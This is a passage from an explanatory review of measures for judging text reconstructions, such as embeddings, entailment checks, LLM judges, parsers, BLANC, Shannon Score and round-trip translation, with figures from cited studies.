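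A stricter threshold would not have fixed this. Frias calculated how often a randomly chosen faithful rewrite would score above a randomly chosen damaged one. This should happen nearly every time. When the damage was a changed quantity or unit, the faithful rewrite scored higher only 16% of the time on one set of texts and 7% on another. When "must" was weakened to "should", the figures were 0% and 12.5%. For negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings, they were 43% and 44%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

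The explanation is the same as for the museum notice. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it faithfully. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept equally many of the original words, the two best embedding setups ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The vectors do contain information about meaning, but differences in wording hide it in ordinary texts. The test sets were small and had a single annotator, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improved an embedding model's results on negation tests by training it further on sentences written to contrast in negation.

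### Checking claims one at a time

An *entailment model* takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first. To use one here, the evaluator splits the source into claims $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and the reconstruction into claims $\hat{c}_1,\dots,\hat{c}_k$, then calculates

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\hat{x}\Rightarrow c_i], \qquad P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[x\Rightarrow \hat{c}_j].$$

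Each term is 1 if the claim follows and 0 if it doesn't. This automates the table of museum facts. With a perfect entailment model, the false copy would score 0.8 and the paraphrase 1.

Entailment models do well on some kinds of text and badly on others. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used a small one to find errors in answers that a system had written from retrieved passages. It found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a large language model acting as judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their sources, its accuracy was 52.2%, when guessing would give 50%. In Frias's tests, an entailment model ranked faithful rewrites above damaged ones 83% of the time on one set of texts, but only 53% on a set from a separate writing session. Reconstructions are usually paraphrases, so these failures matter more here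 than the successes.

Question answering is another way to check claims. The evaluator, or a model, writes questions that the source answers, such as "When does the museum reopen?" A model then answers them from the reconstruction, and the score is the share of answers that match. This can restrict the comparison to facts that matter, but the answers still have to be compared, and word overlap is a poor way to do that. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that "The early Polish state" and "Poland" can be the same answer but share no words, so their F1 is 0. The paper uses a language model to compare the answers instead. A small judge with 4 billion parameters differed from one with 235 billion by only 1.4% in accuracy on average, so comparing short answers doesn't seem to need a very strong model.

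### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can also read both complete texts and grade how well they agree. The simplest method asks for a number from 0 to 100. A more detailed one comes from professional translation and has the name *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). The judge marks each error, gives it a severity, and subtracts points accordingly. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, use these penalties to compare English passages with their back-translations:

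| Severity | Penalty | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | Slight awkwardness that doesn't affect understanding |
| Major | 5 | A mistranslation or other change that alters the meaning |
| Critical | 25 | Complete loss of meaning, invented content, or a danger to safety |

A text passes if it scores at least 80. If the penalties are subtracted from 100, one critical error or five major errors are enough to fail it. The false museum date changes the meaning, so it would normally be a major error, and the notice would pass with 95. If the judge classified the date as invented content, the error would be critical and the notice would fail with 75.

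Longer texts have more room for errors, so some versions adjust for length. With $s_i$ for the penalties and $L$ for the number of words, *LQM* (2026) uses

$$\text{score} = \max\Big(0,\; 100\Big(1-\frac{\sum_i s_i}{L}\Big)\Big).$$

For the 25-word notice, the wrong date would then give 80 as a major error and 0 as a critical one.

The severity labels can therefore matter more than finding the error. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) dropped the critical level from its scheme because of expected disagreement about what belonged there, and kept the 25-point penalty only for translations too garbled to analyze. The size of the penalty varies too. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) tested several values on repeated random samples of translations and found that rankings were much more stable with a 10-point penalty for critical errors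 than with a 25-point penalty (correlations of 0.27 and 0.05).

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes how a model can apply MQM either by listing the errors, from which a program calculates the score, or by giving the score directly. A list is more useful for round-trip checks because a person can verify each entry against the two texts. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of a source and required the judging model to cite one for every error it reported, false alarms fell by about a seventh.

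The language of the texts also affects how reliable the comparison is. *M-GATE* (2026) compares English sentences with their back-translations because language models judge text inconsistently across languages, especially in languages with little training data. Even in English, a judge may overlook a wrong number.

### Parsers for one kind of document

If the source has a regular structure, a program can extract its contents and compare them directly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, the experiment with reversible edits, has such a *parser* for each of 52 kinds of document, from accounting ledgers to crystallography files. The recipe parser extracts ingredients (with quantities and units), steps and tips, compares each part, and computes

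$$\mathrm{sim} = 0.4\,s_{\text{ingredients}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{steps}} + 0.2\,s_{\text{tips}}.$$

Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients has no effect.

The researchers tested each parser by deleting $K$ of a document's $N$ blocks and requiring the score to drop to $1-K/N$ or lower. They also inspected very low scores and corrected parsers that had rejected good documents over trivial formatting. Both checks are sensible, but the deletion test doesn't show whether a parser detects a false statement in a remaining block. Errors in anything the parser doesn't extract also go undetected.

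### How general measures compare with parsers

An appendix to the same paper tests whether general measures could replace this work. The researchers took 9,851 reconstructions, spread as evenly as possible over the 52 kinds of document and the range of parser scores. They scored each reconstruction with eight general measures and calculated each measure's Spearman correlation with the parser's score.

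| Measure | Correlation with parser scores | Cost per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 as judge | 0.634 | $4.87 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.624 | none |
| Nomic embedding model | 0.602 | none |
| OpenAI's small embedding model | 0.567 | $0.16 |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 0.553 | $1.04 |
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.530 | none |
| GPT 5 Nano as judge | 0.526 | $1.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.413 | none |

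ROUGE-L, which is free to run, did almost as well as the strongest judge, OpenAI's GPT 5.4. But many of these cases were easy, because almost any measure will give a low score to a reconstruction that is empty or breaks off halfway. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on a harder subset of about 4,600 reconstructions whose lengths were within 20% of the original's. GPT 5.4's correlation with the parser scores fell to 0.474, so it explained less than a quarter of their variance. BERTScore's fell to 0.284, and the other six measures were between 0.34 and 0.43.

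The measures also erred in opposite directions. ROUGE-L and the Levenshtein ratio tended to give low scores to documents that had changed in wording or layout but not in content, while embeddings and judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors. With the same pass mark, the first two would produce more false fails and the other two more false passes. There are exceptions, and the museum notice shows that an overlap measure can give far too high a score to a document with a single wrong digit.

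All these correlations assume the parser scores are correct. There were no human ratings to check those scores against, so catching an error the parser missed would lower a judge's correlation. Some disagreement may also come from the weights, since a judge that gives more weight to a recipe's steps than to its ingredients will rank recipes differently without being wrong. The correlations also pool all 52 kinds of document, so a measure could rank recipes well and ledgers well but still do badly overall if it gave one kind higher scores than the other.

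BERTScore could read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents that were mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, so its result is weak evidence of how it performs on short texts. GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may be better judges. Still, the hard subset is good evidence against relying on any of these measures to decide whether a particular long document is intact.

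### Choosing a measure

For structured documents such as ledgers, recipes and configuration files, a parser is the best choice if the evaluator has time to write one. Once written, it takes little compute to run, and others can inspect its rules. Exact match is enough when the reconstruction must preserve even the formatting. For programs, evaluators can run the original and the reconstruction on the same tests.

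Overlap scores are a reasonable way to decide which outputs a person should review first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) had a model translate English versions of Pali texts back into Pali and compared the results with the originals using chrF. Reviewing the 20% of translations with the worst scores would have caught 67.1% of the major errors, though only 23.2% of those translations had one. The sample contained unusually many risky translations, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. Overlap scores are much less suitable as a pass mark, because they would reject good paraphrases.

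Embeddings can detect when a reconstruction is off the subject, but they are useful for little else here unless someone has tested them on small changes. For ordinary prose, such as a translated letter or a news article, a strong judge that lists specific errors is probably the best general option, despite its leniency. Claim-by-claim checks make more sense when only certain facts must be preserved. In either case, it is worth using a program to compare the numbers, dates and names in the two texts separately, since a simple search would find the "14" in the museum notice.

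Evaluators can test any of these measures on their own material before using it. For each source, they change a number in one copy, reverse the meaning of a sentence in another, and write a faithful paraphrase. The measure should score the paraphrase higher than the altered copies. The examples should come from several writers. One of Frias's attempts to repair the cosine score, by adjusting for shared wording, reached 75% accuracy on one set of test texts but only 53% on a set from a separate writing session.

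## Reconstructing a document from its summary

An evaluator can run the backward step, from summary to source, in two ways. A model can write out the full source from the summary, or it can read the real source while the evaluator measures how predictable each word is to the model with and without the summary. The first method works with any chatbot and produces a text that people can inspect. The second produces only numbers, but researchers have tested it much more thoroughly against human ratings.

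### Writing the source out

The evaluator first asks a model for a summary of limited length, say 60 words. Without a limit, the model could score best by copying the article. The evaluator then opens a new session, gives a model only the summary and asks it to reconstruct the article. It helps to state the kind of text and its approximate length, because otherwise the model may write one paragraph or ten.

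Zou, Tong and Li (2026), in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write fluent text that keeps the original meaning and adds no new facts. If the result was more than 15% longer or shorter than the estimated length of the original, the model had to try again. A model can meet the length limit without adding facts when it receives most of the original words, as it often did in that study. It can't do so with a real summary, because nobody can turn 60 words into an 800-word article without adding facts. If the evaluator allows invention, most of the reconstruction's claims will be the model's own and reveal little about the summary. If the evaluator allows a short reconstruction, measures such as edit distance will penalize it for its length. Counting how many of the source's facts come back avoids both problems, although the model still gets credit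 for lucky guesses.

The evaluator also has to choose a *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models*, set it to 0, which makes the output repeatable but yields only one reconstruction per input. A higher temperature gives varied reconstructions whose scores can be averaged. If the scores for one summary have a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging three gives a standard error of about 0.06, and averaging 25 gives 0.02. Comparing two summarizing systems is easier because the noise also averages out over documents. With 100 short news passages, Zou and colleagues treated differences in BERTScore below about 0.003 as ties.

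### Ten stories and GPT-4

An early experiment shows how misleading a good score can be. In *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* (2023), Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues took excerpts from ten short stories, including "The Lottery" and "Flowers for Algernon". They had GPT-4 write the compression and decompression prompts to keep their own preferences out of the wording. The compression prompt called for the smallest possible text from which a different GPT-4 model could reconstruct the original, even if people couldn't read it. A model in a separate chat then tried to restore the story from the compressed text.

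GPT-4 reduced the excerpts by 82.5% on average, compared with about 47% for Zlib, a standard compression program that restores every character. But GPT-4 discarded key information to do so, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge. They then tried two prompts, one requiring lossless compression and the other requiring only that the meaning be preserved.

To combine size and accuracy in one number, they proposed *Exact Reconstructive Effectiveness*:

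$$\mathrm{ERE} = \frac{1}{\log(\mathrm{CR})}\times\frac{1}{\mathrm{ED}}.$$

CR is the share of the text that compression removed, and ED is the edit distance between the story and its reconstruction, scaled between 0 and 1. A companion score, *Semantic Reconstruction Effectiveness*, is meant to reward keeping the meaning instead of the characters. The paper describes this score in words but gives no formula. It reports both scores on a scale with a maximum of 1.

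| Method | Size reduction | Edit distance | Cosine similarity | Exact score | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, its own prompt | 82.5% | 0.510 | 0.923 | 0.610 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4, "lossless" prompt | 42.3% | 0.194 | 0.976 | 0.945 | 0.542 |
| GPT-4, "semantic" prompt | 77.2% | 0.556 | 0.936 | 0.622 | 0.949 |
| GPT-3.5, "lossless" prompt | 38.3% | 0.573 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.374 |
| Zlib, strongest setting | 46.9% | 0 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.615 |

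The semantic score ranks GPT-4's own prompt far above zlib, even though zlib restored every word of every story. Cosine similarity is nearly the same for all the methods, so the reduction in size decides the ranking. The logarithm in the exact score is meant to stop a method from winning by deleting nearly all of the text, but dividing by it rewards such deletion. Ignoring the minus sign, removing 99% of a text makes the first factor about 100, while removing 42.3% makes it about 1.2. A perfect copy has an edit distance of 0, which makes the formula divide by zero, so the published scores must include some adjustment.

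The measurements are also questionable. One part of the paper gives GPT-4's average edit distance as 0.369 and cosine similarity as 0.923, while another gives 0.510 and 0.777. GPT-4 had probably seen some of these famous stories in training, so it may have restored part of the text from memory. Despite these problems, the paper still shows that a reconstruction can lose key information and have a cosine similarity above 0.9. It is better to report size and accuracy as separate numbers.

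### Judging a topic name

The shorter the output, the more of the source the backward model has to fill in. Kosar, De Pauw and Daelemans (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Topic Names via Text Reconstruction*, test an extreme case, topic names. A model names the topic of a text, another step writes a new text from the name alone, and BLEU, BERTScore or cosine similarity measures how close the new text is to the original. The method needs no human-written label, which would be an unreliable reference because people choose different names for the same topic.

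Kosar and colleagues argue that scoring topic names by reconstruction favors names that preserve the most important information and counteracts made-up content. They found that it complements the usual measures of topic quality, and they say it also works for summaries, headlines and keywords. Their conference abstract gives no figures.

The method seems better suited to topic names than to summaries, which have to get details such as dates right. A topic name only needs to lead the model to the right subject, and BERTScore and cosine similarity are fairly good at detecting whether two texts share a subject. Any date or price in a text reconstructed from "Museum reopening" is a guess, but that hardly matters for a topic name.

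### Fluent text with missing facts

Recent experiments on compressed text show that a reconstruction can resemble its source without preserving its facts. Zou and colleagues shortened passages of up to 512 characters from BBC news by deleting words, then had Gemini restore them. One method sorts the words into common, medium and rare, deletes from each group in proportion to its size, and keeps all numerals and punctuation. The table shows the results, where entity recall is the share of name mentions in the original that reappear in the reconstruction.

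| Share of text kept | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Entity recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

At 10%, nearly three quarters of the names are gone, but BERTScore is still 0.85. Another deletion method, which strips vowels and shortens words, left only 2.3% of the names recoverable and still scored 0.81. A score of 0.81 is therefore close to what a reconstruction would get with almost none of the source's information. Errors can also be hard to spot in smooth text. In one reconstruction, a "general election" became a "general Kennedy".

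Huang and colleagues tested whether reconstructed problems led to the same answers as the originals. They removed about half of each of 250 school mathematics problems and had LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, write the full problems again. The rebuilt problems had a BERTScore of 0.94, but LLaDA's answers to them matched its answers to the originals only 35.2% of the time. The match rate was 35.6% when LLaDA worked directly from the shortened problems, so restoring the full sentences did not help. These figures probably overstate how much information was missing, because LLaDA solved only 52% of the original problems correctly, and a weak solver may change its answer after a harmless rewording.

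Sometimes the only way to find out what a compressed text contains is to reconstruct the source from it. Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, studied xRAG, which compresses a whole passage into one vector. People can't read the vector, so the researchers had the model that normally uses it write out the passage. On passages xRAG had not seen in training, the reconstructions had a BERTScore of 0.66 and contained 28% of the names and numbers. They mostly had the right topic but lacked the details. When each sentence had its own vector, the original xRAG preserved only 13% of the entities on average, and 9% of the numbers. A new training procedure raised both figures to 50%. This is a good use of the method, because the researchers could see what kind of information was missing and check whether a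 change had helped.

Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SemanticZip*, score facts rather than wording. An independent model expands a compressed code into a list of separate facts, and the main score is the share of critical facts it recovers. They tested this on only five cases, all of which they wrote themselves. They recommend leaving safety-critical and exact details uncompressed, which would mean that a backward model doesn't have to guess a drug dose.

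None of this shows that a high score means a good summary. Zou and colleagues collected human judgments of individual facts, but they did so to assess how well texts survive deletion, not to rate summaries. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to correlate scores for written-out reconstructions with people's ratings of the summaries or compressed prompts themselves. Łajewska and colleagues say that the field still lacks standard measures for such reconstructions.

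### Filling in hidden words

The other approach grew out of Hovy and Lin's letter-guessing Shannon game. In their small trial, a summary cut the number of guesses to about a tenth, and the full text cut it to about a tenth of that. But Egan and colleagues report that guessing with no help sometimes took over three hours, which made the game impractical for routine use.

*Fill in the BLANC* gives the guessing to BERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words. The program takes one sentence of the document, hides every sixth word if it has at least four letters, and asks BERT to restore the hidden words. It does this once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of periods of the same length. Then it shifts the pattern until each eligible word has had its turn. The score is

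$$\mathrm{BLANC} = \frac{S_{01}-S_{10}}{S_{\text{total}}},$$

where $S_{01}$ counts the words that BERT restores only with the summary, $S_{10}$ those it restores only with the periods, and $S_{\text{total}}$ all hidden words. Suppose there are 100 hidden words. BERT gets 30 right both times, 15 only with the summary and 5 only without it. The score is (15 − 5)/100, or 0.10. The 30 easy words don't count, because BERT could guess them anyway. The score is thus a *lift*, an improvement over the blind baseline. In practice it usually lies between 0 and 0.3.

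If a summary copies a sentence from the document, it contains the answers when that sentence is tested, so an optional rule skips copied sentences. Another version of the measure, BLANC-tune, briefly trains BERT on the summary instead of showing BERT the summary during the test, and gives similar scores.

Ten annotators rated 555 machine-written summaries of news articles from 0 to 4. BLANC and ROUGE each agreed with the average rating about as well as the three least typical annotators agreed with the rest. When the test also included 300 human-written summaries, BLANC's correlation with the ratings was 0.22, while a measure that only compares word frequencies in the summary and the article reached 0.28. For German summaries, *Towards Human-Free Automatic Quality Evaluation of German Summarization* (2021) reports that BLANC's correlation with experts' ratings was 0.349 for usefulness and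 0.460 for informativeness. *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020) is more favorable, finding that BLANC, at the settings the paper recommends, responds to almost all of five qualities, including fluency and factual correctness, about as well as a single annotator does.

Part of the disagreement may come from how people rate summaries. *Is human scoring the best criteria for summary evaluation?* (2020) calculates BLANC on only the few sentences of the article where the summary helps most. This raises agreement with human ratings of coherence, consistency and fluency, and choosing sentences that are next to each other raises it further. Raters may be checking a summary against the passage it most resembles instead of the whole article. If so, scores from a measure that covers the whole article will differ from their ratings even when the measure works properly.

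### Adding up the surprise

BLANC counts only whether a guess is right. Egan and colleagues also use how confident the model was. A language model gives every possible next word a probability $p$, and the *surprisal* of the word that actually follows is $-\log p$. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/64 has 6 bits. Adding up the surprisal of every word in a document $D$ gives its information content for that model:

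$$I(D) = -\sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The model then repeats the calculation with the summary $S$ in front of the document, which gives $I(D\mid S)$. The *Information Difference* is the surprise that the summary removes:

$$\mathrm{ID}(D,S) = I(D) - I(D\mid S).$$

In the museum notice, a model that has read "Tickets cost" might give "12" a probability of 1/64, or 1/2 if it has also read a summary that mentions the price. The summary then saves 5 bits. A summary with the wrong date, 14 May, might lower the probability of the true "4" from 1/32 to 1/256. Encoding "4" would then take 8 bits instead of 5, so the false date reduces the total saving by 3 bits. Omitting the date would have left the total unchanged.

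Long documents contain more surprise to remove. The *Shannon Score* therefore divides by the amount that the best possible help, the document itself, would remove:

$$s(D,S) = \frac{I(D)-I(D\mid S)}{I(D)-I(D\mid D)}.$$

Egan and colleagues illustrate this with a news passage about Varvara, a gray whale that swam nearly 14,000 miles. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns the passage an information content of 580. This falls to 482 when the model is first given a good one-sentence summary, which says that Varvara swam a record distance from Russia to Mexico. It falls to 540 when the model is instead given a nonsensical sentence made mostly of words from the passage, such as "humpback", "Pacific" and "website". Given the passage itself, the figure is 52 rather than 0 because the model still has to predict how each sentence begins.

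| | Good summary | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Information Difference | 580 − 482 = 98 | 580 − 540 = 40 |
| Shannon Score | 98/528 = 0.19 | 40/528 = 0.08 |

The good summary makes "gray" and "Varvara" easier to predict. It does the same for "Pacific" and "journey", which fit the subject but don't appear in the summary. The good summary correctly scores higher than the nonsense, but the nonsense still gets about 40% of the good summary's score because it has the right vocabulary.

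In a larger check on 100 news articles, the human-written summary always scored higher than both a scrambled version of itself and the summary of another article. But no human-written summary scored above 0.4, so a pass mark near 1 would make no sense, and the score is useful only for comparing summaries.

### How well it agrees with experts

The main test used a version of SummEval with 1,700 summaries, produced by 17 systems that each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts rated every summary for coherence (whether the sentences form a whole), consistency with the article's facts, fluency of the individual sentences, and relevance of the selected content. Egan and colleagues ranked the systems by average score and used Kendall's coefficient to compare this ranking with the experts'.

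| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Difference | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Shannon Score | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Summary length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

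Information Difference led on coherence and relevance, and unlike ROUGE-1 and chrF, it needs no reference summaries. Its 0.66 for relevance means that it put 113 of the 136 pairs of systems in the same order as the experts. On consistency, it did slightly worse than simply measuring how much text a summary copies, probably because these older systems made most of their factual errors when they wrote their own sentences.

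Such a measure should capture coverage best, but the evidence that it does is mixed. On two older sets of summaries, the Shannon Score had Spearman correlations of 0.29 and 0.57 with human coverage scores, while ROUGE-1 had correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. The comparison favors ROUGE because the human judges measured how much of a *reference* summary each system's summary covered, not how much of the article.

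Ranking 17 systems by their average scores over 100 articles also doesn't show that the score can judge a single summary. *References Matter* (2025) found weak or no correlation between several reference-based measures and human ratings of individual summaries. The correlations were lower for summaries by modern language models than for those by SummEval's older systems, which fits earlier evidence that correlations with human ratings fall as summaries improve. Information Difference may have the same weakness, since good summaries differ in subtler ways. Newer measures also now match it on consistency. *LongSumEval* (2026), which scores a summary by comparing answers to questions about it, reports a Kendall correlation of 0.683 on SummEval, but only 0.203 on a different set of news summaries.

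Replacing the smallest version of GPT-2 with the largest, which has over 12 times as many parameters, lowered the correlation between Information Difference and relevance from 0.66 to 0.59. The larger models predicted the articles better both with and without the summary, so the difference between the two hardly changed. Letting the model also see the preceding sentence of the article lowered the correlation with relevance to 0.54 but raised the correlation with consistency from 0.63 to 0.66. Only 17 systems were ranked, so some of these changes may be due to chance. All these models date from 2020 or earlier and were not trained to follow instructions. A current model might make much better use of the summary if told that it summarizes the text that follows.

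Darrin and colleagues object that BLANC and Information Difference lack theoretical support and rest on correlations with human ratings, which tie the results to a particular dataset. The subtraction in Information Difference has a clear meaning if the model's probabilities are accurate, but GPT-2's are rough estimates. Egan and colleagues also gave GPT-2 the articles one sentence at a time, treating the sentences as unrelated, because it could process only 1,024 tokens at once.

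### Long summaries and copied ones

Longer summaries tend to score higher on both probability measures because they can reveal more of the source. Across the 1,700 SummEval summaries, the Spearman correlation with summary length was 0.54 for Information Difference and 0.43 for the Shannon Score, but only 0.21 for the experts' relevance ratings and close to 0 for their other ratings. Both measures also correlated with the length of copied passages (0.46 and 0.45), as did the experts' consistency ratings (0.40) and, less strongly, their relevance ratings (0.20).

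The Shannon Score also tends to be lower when the article is long relative to its summary (correlation −0.61), while Information Difference hardly changes (−0.09). The division causes this, because a 60-word summary can remove a large share of the surprise in a 200-word article but not in a 2,000-word one. BLANC has the same bias, and its scores have a correlation of 0.76 with the summary's length as a share of the article's.

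The simplest remedy is to compare only summaries of equal length. Where that isn't possible, *Fill in the BLANC* suggests dividing the score by the summary's share of the article's length. He et al. divide the information in a condensed text by its number of tokens. They found that a 7-billion-parameter model conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, and that final answers based on its text were 1.6 times as accurate. But dividing by length can overcorrect, because the first few words of a summary usually do the most to make the article predictable. A headline may then score higher than a full summary that readers would find more useful.

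None of these corrections deals with copying. If a summary repeats three sentences word for word, those sentences become very easy for the model to predict, while an equally informative paraphrase leaves their wording harder to predict. The BLANC rule for skipping copied sentences helps, but a summarizer could evade it by changing one word.

### Predicting the summary from the source

An evaluator can also reverse the calculation to test faithfulness, by measuring how much the source helps a model predict the summary. If the summary mentions a café that isn't in the museum's notice, for example, reading the notice won't help the model predict that detail.

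Jung and colleagues use both directions in InfoSumm, a method for training a small summarizer. In their faithfulness test, which hides words in the summary, a summary $y$ of a document $x$ passes if

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid y_{\text{mask}},\,x)}{p(y\mid y_{\text{mask}})} > \tau_F,$$

where $y_{\text{mask}}$ is the summary with words hidden and $\tau_F$ is a fixed pass mark. The coverage test swaps the two texts and makes the pass mark proportional to $|y|/|x|$, the summary's relative length, which builds the correction for length into the test.

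In theory, both directions measure the same quantity, the *pointwise mutual information* of the two texts:

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)} = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

The amount of information a summary shares with its source can measure both faithfulness and coverage, depending on what the evaluator compares it with. Suppose a short headline about the museum contains 20 bits, the full notice contains 100, and the two share 16. The shared bits make up 80% of the headline, which suggests that the headline is faithful, but only 16% of the notice, so the headline's coverage is low. Jung and colleagues separate the two properties in a similar way by hiding different words and setting different pass marks.

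To test whether the scores match human judgment, Jung and colleagues had models write ten summaries of each article and picked the one with the highest sum of the two scores. Annotators found that this made ChatGPT's summaries slightly more faithful and complete but less fluent, and improved those of Jung and colleagues' own model in every respect. The scores also predicted the quality of human-written summaries in a news dataset, most reliably for very good and very bad ones. They are therefore more useful for discarding obvious failures than for choosing between two decent summaries.

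This test can miss a single wrong date among 50 well-supported words, so it helps to look at the words separately. A faithful paraphrase scores lower than a copied sentence, because the source doesn't show which synonyms the summarizer will choose. The scoring model also has to give bad text a low probability. Because He and colleagues found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave nonsense a high probability, they mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion. Their comparison with the other documents in a collection also exposes empty summaries. "The article describes recent events" would fit every document and score about zero.

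### Choosing between writing and scoring

| | Writing the source out | Measuring predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the model | Writes a full-length text, several times | Reads the source two or three times |
| Access needed | Any chat interface | Probabilities for every word of a given text |
| Separate comparison measure | Needed | Not needed |
| Guessing without the summary | Needs a separate blind run | Already subtracted |
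| What the evaluator can inspect | A readable reconstruction | The words that became easier or harder to predict |

Measuring predictability is usually faster than generating a reconstruction, because a model writes one token at a time but can process all the words of an existing text at once. Calculating a Shannon Score took 13 seconds per summary with the smallest GPT-2 and 59 with the largest, on a single graphics processor and without any attempt to speed it up. However, many companies let customers see what a model writes but not the probability it assigns to a text they supply, so evaluators often have to run an open model on their own computers. Gilbert and colleagues, by contrast, typed their GPT-4 prompts into the ChatGPT website.

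A low score also calls for a different response in each case. When a written reconstruction scores badly, the evaluator can read it and may find that a fact is missing, that the model invented a different story, or that the text is right but its wording lowered the similarity score. A low Information Difference means that the summary did little to help this model predict this exact text. The summary may be poor, but the model may also be bad at using summaries, or it may have predicted the article so well on its own that the summary could add little. If the model memorized the article in training, even a good summary can therefore get a low Information Difference, while a written reconstruction would give a bad summary a high score.

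Before using either method, an evaluator should compare the summary directly with its source. *DocAsRef* (2022) did this with BERTScore. On three sets of human ratings, it outperformed most other measures that need no reference summary. A round trip is worth the extra work only if it does better than that. For summaries, writing out the source has not yet been shown to do better, though it is a good way to find out what kind of information a summarizer tends to lose.

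## Translating there and back

When free translation websites spread in the late 1990s, many users could not read the language they were translating into, so they tested a site by translating a text into that language and back, then checking how it had changed. Specialists had warned against this method since at least 1990, but apparently nobody published a test of it until *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) reported two experiments. In both, the method did poorly as a test of translation quality. Later studies, with better measures and better translators, give much more support for using it to rank translation systems, but the evidence for using it to judge a single translation is still weak.

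### Five websites and four texts

Somers first tested whether users could choose a translation site by comparing round trips. Five sites each translated four texts of about 100 sentences, then translated their own output back. Three of the texts were French and were translated into English. They were the web pages of two tourist offices and a parliamentary debate. The fourth was an English debate, translated into German. For each of the 20 results, Somers compared the translation with a reference to get a forward BLEU score, and the reconstruction with the source to get a round-trip BLEU score. If round trips were a good guide, a high forward score would usually go with a high round-trip score.

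Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was −0.04, close to zero. For two of the four texts, the site with the best forward score ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip.

The round-trip score was often higher than the forward score, especially when the translation was bad. This was probably because the sites translated word for word when they could not analyze a sentence, and the backward step turned those words back into roughly the original ones. These words raised the BLEU score even in a scrambled order. One sentence about an acquittal in Russia came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released", and still had a BLEU score of 0.59.

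Somers's best-known example is "tit for tat", which the site Babelfish translated into Portuguese as the meaningless "melharuco para o tat". It translated "tit" as the bird and left "tat" in English. Translating back into English turned the bird into "tit" again and left "tat" unchanged, which reproduced the original phrase. Copying explains why the round trip hid the error in "tat", but "tit" was mistranslated and the backward step reversed the mistake.

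A round trip can also make a good translation look bad. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, then turned the Italian into "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". A user who saw only the English would have wrongly blamed the translation into Italian.

The second experiment tested whether web designers could use a round trip to predict how well their pages would translate. Somers compared three of the difficult texts with three easy ones: Goldilocks, some Canadian weather forecasts and phrases for tourists. The easy texts got better forward scores, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.31, though six texts are too few for that figure to mean much.

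Somers's results were less negative than the paper's conclusion, which quotes a song to say that round-trip translation is good for "absolutely nothing". With a different measure, an F-score based on matching words, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.59. Somers called 0.61 nowhere near useful, but later researchers have counted some lower correlations as successes. Somers also acknowledged that shared vocabulary raises the score on both measures whether or not the text makes sense, and that human ratings might change the result.

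A year later, van Zaanen and Zwarts tried to reduce the effect of any one system's errors by using several systems (*Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*). They still concluded that the method was a bad way to measure translation quality, according to *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (Crone, Power and Weldon, 2020).

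### Replacing BLEU

Moon and colleagues suspected that BLEU was the problem. They cited a 2010 experiment in which human ratings of the translations and of the round trips had a significant positive correlation. A measure that gives credit for paraphrases might therefore make the method work.

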